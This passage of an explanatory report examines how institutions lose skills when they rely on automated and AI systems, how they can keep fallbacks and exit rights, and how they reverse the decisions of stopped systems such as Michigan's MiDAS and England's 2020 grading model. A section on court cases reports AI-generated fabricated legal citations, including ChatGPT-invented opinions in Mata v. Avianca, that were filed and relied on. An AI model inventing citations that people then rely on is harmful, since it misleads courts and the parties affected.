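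The workers in Lambiotte's model only imitate each other, but a manager can plan. Suppose b is 0.6 and a manager orders a team with no remaining skill to stop using AI. In the model, the team's work is worse than the AI's for about four and a half weeks, and the team makes up the loss after about 11 weeks. Staying with the AI would then be harmful lock-in, because the team could end it by working without the AI for a few months. Real caseworkers may need years to become experts, though, and claimants would suffer much of the harm from their mistakes. Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so neither the 0.32 nor the four months is a forecast.

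### What happened to doctors who used AI

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software to mark suspicious growths on the screen, then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

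The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Other causes are harder to rule out. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggests that doctors may have been tired or short of time. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months. The study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of advanced growths found per examination did not significantly fall, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

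Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with the original 28.4%, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. A heavier workload could have lowered detection both with and without the AI. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may also shift their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably takes over one part. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for better trials.

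A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2% after losing it, not a significant difference. Less experienced doctors found more with the AI, but afterwards they did no better or worse than at the start, once the team adjusted for differences between patients.

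Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. An unexpected outage would leave staff in the Polish doctors' position, still used to having help. The Norwegian result is more relevant to a planned shutdown, but the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI and may never have relied on it, which makes the result less reassuring.

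Beginners may even benefit from training with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that, among six doctors, those who had trained with AI later did better than those who had trained without it (*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

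Randomised experiments give clearer evidence about learning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, and those who had AI help did worse and gave up more readily when they later had to work alone. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), unrestricted AI lowered school pupils' later unassisted results in mathematics, while a tutor that guided them largely avoided this. Such experiments mostly show people failing to learn a skill, not experts losing one they already had.

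People may also misjudge what they can do without AI. In a game experiment, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people who had practised with AI had no reliable advantage when working without it, yet rated their unassisted success higher than people who had never had it did. An office therefore has to test its staff's skills, because their confidence could be misleading.

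### Why staff may stop checking

Caseworkers could keep some of their skill by checking the AI's work carefully. Hila's delegation-verification model explains why they might not. Suppose checking a file costs a caseworker 4 points of effort and improves the office's shared records, which is worth 3 points to her and 3 to her colleague. Her own result is then:

| | Colleague checks | Colleague does not check |
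|---|---|---|
| She checks | 2 | −1 |
| She does not check | 3 | 0 |

She gains 1 point by not checking, whatever her colleague does. Her colleague faces the same choice, so neither checks and both end up with 0, although both would have had 2 if they had checked. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

In larger groups, Hila expects careful people to give up checking because they fall behind those who accept everything. Checking also takes more effort for people who know less about the subject, so it may become harder as their skill declines. However, Hila considers it plausible that a minority will keep checking, especially where colleagues discuss and agree on standards.

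An institution can change the payoffs. Suppose the office allows time for checking, and this halves the points she loses by checking, from 4 to 2. Checking is then better for her whatever her colleague does. If he checks, she gets 4 points by checking and 3 by not checking. If he doesn't, she gets 1 and 0. A rule that demands checks but leaves the case targets unchanged would mostly lead staff to record checks they hadn't done properly.

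### How much work to do without AI

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, recommend doing 20% of tasks without AI, or one day a week. The paradox in the title is that a better AI can leave people much less capable, because they delegate more to it. In their model, capability H changes according to

dH/dt = α·(H + ε)·(1 − H)·(1 − D) − β·H·D,

where D is the share of work that people delegate, α and β are the speeds of learning and forgetting, and ε is a small ability to learn from nothing. People delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are and when others delegate. With an AI capability of 0.9, the simulations gave:

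| Share of tasks that people must do without AI | Capability in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The 20% rule nearly doubles capability but leaves it well below 0.5, Park and colleagues' threshold for resilience. Only the 40% rule reaches that threshold. The simulations also assume that AI can do 70% of tasks and fails 5% of the time, and that people face moderate pressure to copy each other.

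The model rests on little evidence. Park and colleagues based each field's rate of forgetting on a single figure, which for medicine was the disputed Polish result. They also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, but acknowledge that this cannot show what caused the scores to fall. The 20% is still a reasonable first guess for an office that has no data of its own.

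Park and colleagues are more pessimistic about recovery than Lambiotte because they assume that learning requires existing skill. With no delegation and ε at 0.01, people in their model learn about 17 times faster at a capability of 0.2 than at 0. In Lambiotte's model, people learn fastest when they have no skill. A caseworker who once did the job and can ask experienced colleagues probably resembles Lambiotte's workers. An office where nobody remembers how to decide a claim is closer to Park and colleagues' model, so it is worth keeping at least a few experts.

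Suppose 50 caseworkers decide 50,000 claims a year. If they decide only the 2% random sample described earlier without seeing the AI's scores, each gets 20 such claims a year, which is probably too little practice. Deciding 20% of claims this way would give each caseworker 200. If a claim takes twice as long without AI, this would increase total work by 20%. The office could start with 10%, test staff every quarter on closed files with known answers, and raise the share if results fall.

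Quiet periods are a good time for staff to practise working without the AI. Park and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator recommends more manual flying during low-workload parts of a flight. Where the AI clearly makes better decisions, staff should practise on closed files or simulations, so that training doesn't lead to worse decisions for claimants or patients.

### Drills and the people who would take over

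Practice maintains individual skill, and a shutdown drill tests whether the whole office can manage without the system. If the 50 caseworkers worked at half speed without it, they could decide about 500 of the 1,000 claims that arrive each week, so a four-week outage would leave about 2,000 undecided. The fallback plan therefore has to state which work can wait. The office might keep paying existing claimants, decide urgent new claims and postpone routine fraud checks.

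Who still has the skill also matters. In one of Lambiotte's settings, where 70% of workers used AI, skill held by someone who worked without AI contributed about three times as much to a return as the same amount held by an AI user. An office could keep a small team that works without AI and rotate people through it, so that it doesn't lose its fallback if one person resigns.

Cutting staff before the new system is shown to work removes this protection. According to Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*, a commentary from May 2026, the US General Services Administration lost nearly 40% of its staff from October 2024 and then announced plans to automate a million hours of work a year. At 1,800 hours per person, that is the work of about 550 people. If the automation works poorly, the agency may have to recruit and train people before it can go back to doing the work the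 old way.

### Contracts that allow an institution to leave

The same commentary describes a government that relies heavily on AI suppliers. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, a network of systems built by contractors led by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone feeds and other intelligence and suggests targets to strike. This work took thousands of people two decades ago, but a handful of operators can now do it. An official told Wired that output rose from fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven to more than 5,000 during the 2026 war with Iran.

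Without Maven, the Pentagon could hardly keep up that pace unless it rebuilt a large workforce or found another supplier. It depends on this capability, which several contractors provide. The commentary does not describe any attempt to stop using Maven, so the case does not show how difficult or expensive that would be.

An institution has most bargaining power before it signs. It should secure the following and test each one while the contract is still running:

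| What the contract should secure | Why the institution needs it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Case data and outcomes in a common format | Staff or a new supplier can continue the work | Load an export into another system |
| Logs of inputs, scores, settings and overrides | Investigators can see how the system affected a decision | Reconstruct 20 old decisions from the logs |
| Old model versions | The institution can find decisions that a fault changed | Rerun 100 old cases and compare the scores |
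| The right to leave, with a fixed fee and help with the transfer | The supplier cannot set the price of leaving afterwards | Work out the full cost of leaving every year |

The contract should also set the renewal price, because staff may have lost their skills by the time an introductory discount ends. The Post Office's Horizon prosecutions show why access to logs matters.

What a supplier can hand over depends on the kind of system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems with hand-written rules, systems that learn their rules, and general-purpose models. An office can ask for the complete code of a rule-based system. The owner of a commercial language model will probably refuse to hand over the model, so the office should at least keep its own instructions, the outputs and a set of test cases for trying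 out a replacement. If the office can run a model on its own computers, it can keep the old version for as long as it likes.

These rights are of little use if nobody in the office can exercise them. Rystrøm and colleagues say a capable public body needs the in-house skill to buy, maintain and oversee AI systems. An office that has to hire its supplier to read its own logs still depends on that supplier.

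### Skills that people can safely give up

Few offices regret that their staff no longer add up payments by hand. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that people working with AI are often more capable than people working alone, and that much research on earlier technologies is evidence against the fear of deskilling. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI with calculators and autopilots, and argue that giving up a skill becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to keep the abilities people need when the automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

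This suggests that an office should keep a skill that meets two conditions. First, people need it to run the essential service during an outage or to notice that the system is wrong. Second, the office could not relearn it, hire it or replace it with another tool before serious harm occurred. Adding up payments does not meet the second condition, because any spreadsheet can do it. Neither does formatting letters, because a late or badly formatted letter does little harm. The office should keep the skill of judging whether a payslip explains a large deposit, because a caseworker without it cannot tell when the fraud model is wrong, even if the model never has an outage.

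Park and colleagues extended their model to two skills and let people use the time saved on one to improve the other. Total capability rose slightly while the AI was good at only one skill, but both skills collapsed once it was good at both. A manager who says that AI frees staff for harder work should therefore be able to name that work and, as AI improves, check every year that people are still doing it.

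### How to expose a fallback that exists only on paper

A fallback can fail even when the office has written instructions, a list of trained staff and a record of successful drills. The staff on the list may have left. Managers may have announced the drills weeks ahead, chosen their best people and given them easy claims. The "manual" procedure may depend on summaries or risk scores that the AI produced earlier, or on a login that stops working when the supplier's system does.

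An auditor can test whether staff can still work without the system by choosing ten caseworkers at random, cutting off their access to it and its stored output without warning, and giving them a week of ordinary claims. A second person should check the decisions before they take effect. If the plan assumes 10 claims per person and the ten caseworkers finish 60 instead of 100, an office that planned to handle 500 claims a week without the system can handle about 300. The auditor should also compare the caseworkers' errors with those of colleagues who still have the AI, because staff can meet a speed target by approving everything.

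The result of a drill should lead to changes, such as more staff, more practice or a revised list of work that can wait. If the same drill fails in the same way a year later, the office does not have a working fallback. It is even better to have a set of independent decisions already made. England could drop its exam-grading algorithm within days in 2020 because teachers had already submitted their own grades.

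## Undoing past decisions after a system is stopped

Stopping a system prevents new errors, but its past decisions stay in force until someone reverses them. After England dropped the exam algorithm, the exam boards still had to replace hundreds of thousands of results and send the new ones to schools and universities. In *The Reversal Gap*, Zinner (2026) uses the title phrase for the time between stopping a system and reversing its decisions. The gap lasted days in England but years in Michigan, which turned off its automated fraud findings in 2015.

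### A-level grades in England

A-levels are the exams on which English universities base most of their offers. When the government cancelled them in 2020 because of the pandemic, teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. A statistical model then adjusted the grades, because Ofqual, England's exam regulator, wanted national results to stay close to those of previous years. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* explains that such models combined the teachers' grades and rankings with earlier results.

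According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), the model lowered 39.1% of 718,276 A-level grades and raised 2.2%. About two-thirds of students had at least one grade lowered.

Students received these results on Thursday 13 August. *Cancellation of 2020 exams and 2021 exams series* (Halfon, 2020), a letter from the chair of Parliament's education committee, describes the confusion that followed. On Saturday, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, but removed them at about 11pm because they did not match ministers' wishes. Its board met several times that weekend. On Monday 17 August, Ofqual announced that every student would get the school's grade unless the model's was higher. Revised grades reached schools and colleges on 19 August, according to *Coronavirus COVID-19 cancellation of GCSEs, AS and A levels in 2020* (2020). Ofqual took four days to withdraw the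 model's grades, and the exam boards needed two more to deliver the replacements.

The replacement grades had faults too. The share of entries graded A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019. Some schools had marked more strictly than others, so students with equally good work could get different grades. But the model was not very accurate either. Halfon puts its predictive accuracy at around 60%.

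Many students who had studied outside a school had no replacement grade. Tes reports that only 3,300 of these private candidates received A-level grades that summer, because exam centres had little or no evidence of their work. The others had to wait for exams in the autumn.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) could take an unemployment claim from first suspicion to penalty without human involvement. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* sets out the process:

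1. MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had declared. The agency often averaged wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged annual income.
2. If the figures did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, by post or through an online account.
3. If she did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it recorded intentional fraud. Some answers had the same result, even if she stated that she had not meant to give false information.
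4. It demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.
5. If she did not appeal within 30 days, the state could take her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

Stopping the system left the existing debts in place. Claimants sued, and the state agreed in a settlement to suspend collection and review the old findings. But the agency kept taking money from one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, until July 2016, eleven months after the automatic decisions ended.

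Another claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, owed the agency $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She had not read the agency's messages, and she discovered the full amount in her credit report. She filed for bankruptcy in September 2016. The following January, the agency opposed cancelling the debt, arguing that she had committed fraud. About a month later, it issued a new decision on whether she had. The same court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* helps explain why the agency asserted fraud before issuing that decision. Its bankruptcy unit had no procedure for checking whether a fraud finding was valid, and the head of its collection unit had no power to stop collection.

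The best-known statistic about MiDAS is that about 93% of some 22,000 fraud findings involved no fraud. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an appeal ruling, credits this to a review by the state's Auditor General. However, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a 2016 review of more than 20,000 computer-decided cases as part of the agency's own work, so the figure may come from there. The agency's final report, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covers more cases and gives lower rates:

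| Who decided that there was fraud | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the computer opened the case | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud, so these rates don't mean that the claimants owed nothing. The 44% also shows that a human decision-maker may add little protection. According to the federal court, staff could make fraud findings using the same decision rules as the computer.

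By August 2017 the agency had reversed about 44,000 findings and was refunding $20.8 million. Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund the agency had seized, sued in September 2015. The agency declared its findings against him "null and void" that month and later returned his money, but the Michigan Supreme Court did not settle that claimants could seek damages until *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). A $20 million settlement followed, which a court approved in January 2024. The nine years that Dedyaev gives for Michigan's reversal evidently include this dispute.

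### What carries over to language models

Neither system was a language model. The federal court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", since it followed fixed rules. The administrative problem is the same for any software, because a debt stays on someone's credit file whether fixed rules or a language model put it there.

A language model's errors are likely to be harder to find than those of a fixed rule. Averaging quarterly wages accounted for 72% of the fraud findings Michigan reversed in the first months of 2017. Because this was a single rule, the agency could look for every case where it had used the rule. A language model may misread one payslip and correctly read another that looks almost the same, and it may give a different answer if the office runs it again. The office therefore needs the original input and output for each case, and has to check files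 individually or by sample. It also needs to know where staff pasted the model's summaries, because a paragraph in a case file may not show that software wrote it.

### What made England's reversal faster

To reverse a verdict, an institution has to know whom it concerns, what should replace it and who else is acting on it. It also needs the evidence and the legal power to make the change. England had nearly all of this on the day it withdrew the grades:

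| What repair requires | England | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence kept outside the system | Teachers' grades from before the model ran | Weekly wage records, often held only by employers |
| A fallback | The school's grade | None for old findings, which staff had to review |
| A list of everyone affected | Exam boards' records of every entry | Case records, but no agreed list for compensation until 2023 |
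| Authority to reverse in bulk | One decision by Ofqual covered every student | The settlement required a review of the findings |
| A record of where each verdict went | Mainly schools, colleges and the university admissions service | Tax authorities, employers, courts and credit files |

Evidence is independent of a system only if it survives the system's failure. Zinner describes a 2008 election in Humboldt County, California, in which counting software deleted 197 postal ballots from one precinct and left no trace in its audit log. Volunteers discovered the deletion because they had scanned all the paper ballots separately. The official audit would have missed it because it covered only ballots cast at polling places.

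Authority to reverse decisions in bulk is valuable because individual review keeps innocent people waiting. If Michigan had cancelled all 40,195 computer-decided findings in August 2015, about 34,000 that it later reversed would have ended up to two years sooner. It would also have cancelled about 6,000 that it later upheld, though it could have reopened any that looked suspicious. For the cases that investigators had decided, suspending collection and reviewing each file was easier to defend, because cancelling them all would have removed about 12,700 findings that the agency later upheld and only 9,900 that it reversed.

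### A procedure for the welfare office

Suppose the welfare office finds that its old fraud model wrongly treated back pay as undeclared income. It could repair the damage in this order:

1. Stop the consequences on the day it stops the model. The office suspends debt collection and penalties, and tells courts and other agencies not to rely on the findings for now.
2. Save the evidence before the supplier's contract ends, including the inputs, scores, settings, logs and the version of the model that made each decision.
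3. List everyone affected, using the record of decisions. A list of complaints would leave out people who paid without protest. The office should also include people who appealed and lost, whom Michigan's review left out.
4. Decide what happens when evidence is missing. Michigan reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. Under the opposite rule, claimants would have paid for their employers' silence.
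5. Reverse the verdicts, starting with people who are losing income or a home. Each new decision should state separately whether the fraud finding, the repayment, the penalty and the interest still stand.
6. Correct every copy. The office writes to debt collectors, the tax authority, credit agencies, courts, prosecutors and other benefit offices, and asks each to confirm the change and pass it on.
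7. Repay people without making them apply. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), 8,205 people were eligible for Michigan's compensation, but only 3,206 claimed it.
8. Make sure the news arrives. The post office returned Mendyk's notice of a new decision as undeliverable, so an office should look for current addresses in tax or payroll records.
9. Draw 100 people at random and check whether the old finding has disappeared from every database that received it.

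Even a careful office can leave many copies uncorrected. If each false finding is in four other databases and each correction has a 95% chance of succeeding, about 1,850 out of 10,000 people would still have a false finding in at least one of them.

The office also has to reopen decisions that relied on the old verdict. The woman in the housing example would have scored below the limit without the fraud finding, but deleting the finding does not give her housing support. The housing office has to decide her application again, and the developers have to remove the label "fraud" from her record before they train another model on it.

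### Invented court cases that outlived a warning

When a false claim is made in public, nobody has a list of the people who received it. Such a claim can last even after someone points it out, as *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in the US state of Georgia, shows. A woman asked the trial court to reopen her divorce because, she argued, her husband had not properly notified her of the proceedings. The judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent court cases and appeared to have been written by the husband's lawyer. When the woman appealed and pointed out the false cases, the lawyer replied by citing more cases that were invented or irrelevant.

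In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected that generative AI had produced the false citations but made no finding about how they got into the order.

The judge's signature made the invented cases more credible. A lawyer who later came across the order might have trusted it as a real court document and copied its citations without looking them up. Cancelling an order ends its legal force, but copies can remain in databases and on other lawyers' computers. An article that exposes a false citation often repeats it, so a search tool that ignores the context may present the citation as genuine.

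A *retraction* has similar limits, as in the supplement example, because it warns only people who return to the original publication. Notices sent directly to people who relied on the claim can reach more of them, if someone knows who they are. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York ordered two lawyers who had submitted opinions invented by ChatGPT to write to every judge whom those opinions falsely named as an author. A journal could write to everyone who cited a retracted paper to ask whether their conclusions depended on it, but it would have no way to identify readers who learned of the claim from a private chatbot conversation.

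### What developers can remove from a trained model

A language model does not store each claim as a separate entry that developers can delete. They have several partial remedies:

| Measure | What it can achieve | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a page from the search index | The chatbot stops retrieving that page | Copies on other pages, and anything the model learned in training |
| Block or correct an answer | Users of that product see the correction | The same claim in reply to a differently worded question |
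| Train the model further to suppress the claim, known as *unlearning* | The model usually stops repeating it | Hidden traces that later changes can bring back |
| Train a new model without the false text | The deleted text has no influence | The influence of copies that the developers missed |

Unlearning can look more complete than it is. In *Does Your LLM Truly Unlearn?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested methods for removing selected knowledge from a model while preserving its general usefulness. The models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers stored the models' parameters less precisely, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. Developers should therefore repeat their tests on the version that people will use.

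None of these measures reliably prevents invented citations. A model can produce a convincing case name by combining patterns from thousands of real ones, so there may be no false text in its training data to delete. Courts and publishers need to look up every citation in an independent database and check that the source supports the claim. A small fraud model is easier to repair because its owner can correct the labels and retrain it at modest cost.

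### The cost of reopening settled cases

Courts and agencies have good reasons to treat old decisions as final. Witnesses forget, employers throw away payroll records, and a university cannot give the same place to two students. Reviewing old files also takes up caseworkers' time and delays new claims.

Michigan's courts treated past decisions as final even after the state had admitted widespread errors. At the settlement hearing, Nakeya Brown objected that she had been denied compensation although the state had seized her tax refund within the eligible period. An administrative judge had ruled her ineligible for benefits because she had left her job voluntarily, a finding she disputed. The settlement judge sympathised but said he had no authority to change that ruling. In another case, the Michigan Court of Appeals (2023) was still considering a claimant's late protest against fraud findings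 from 2014.

Letting past decisions stand is easiest to defend when people had a fair chance to object. Michigan's claimants had that chance on paper. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023, reproduced by FindLaw), a federal appeals court found that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and could use several levels of appeal before the state took any money. The court therefore granted two supervisors immunity, without deciding whether the notices had been adequate.

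But the agency's own review suggests that the deadlines shut out many people with good cases. Claimants had appealed only 4,955 of about 67,700 fraud findings, or 7%. When the agency reviewed the rest, it reversed 70% of them, so it could not reasonably have taken a failure to appeal as agreement.

An office can estimate when reopening a category of cases is worth the cost. If rechecking a file costs €100 and a wrong finding costs the claimant €2,400, rechecking every file costs less than leaving the errors in place once more than about 4% of the findings are wrong. The error rates in both groups of Michigan cases were far above that. If a random sample shows a much lower error rate, the office can leave the category closed and reopen individual cases when someone brings new evidence.

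Institutions can reopen past decisions without unsettling everyone. England let students keep the model's grade if it was higher, so nobody lost a result they already had. An office can promise that a review will never increase a debt. Legislators can go further. In 2024, Britain's quashed Horizon convictions by statute, accepting that this might clear some guilty people because they thought it would be worse to make hundreds of innocent people prove their cases one at a time.
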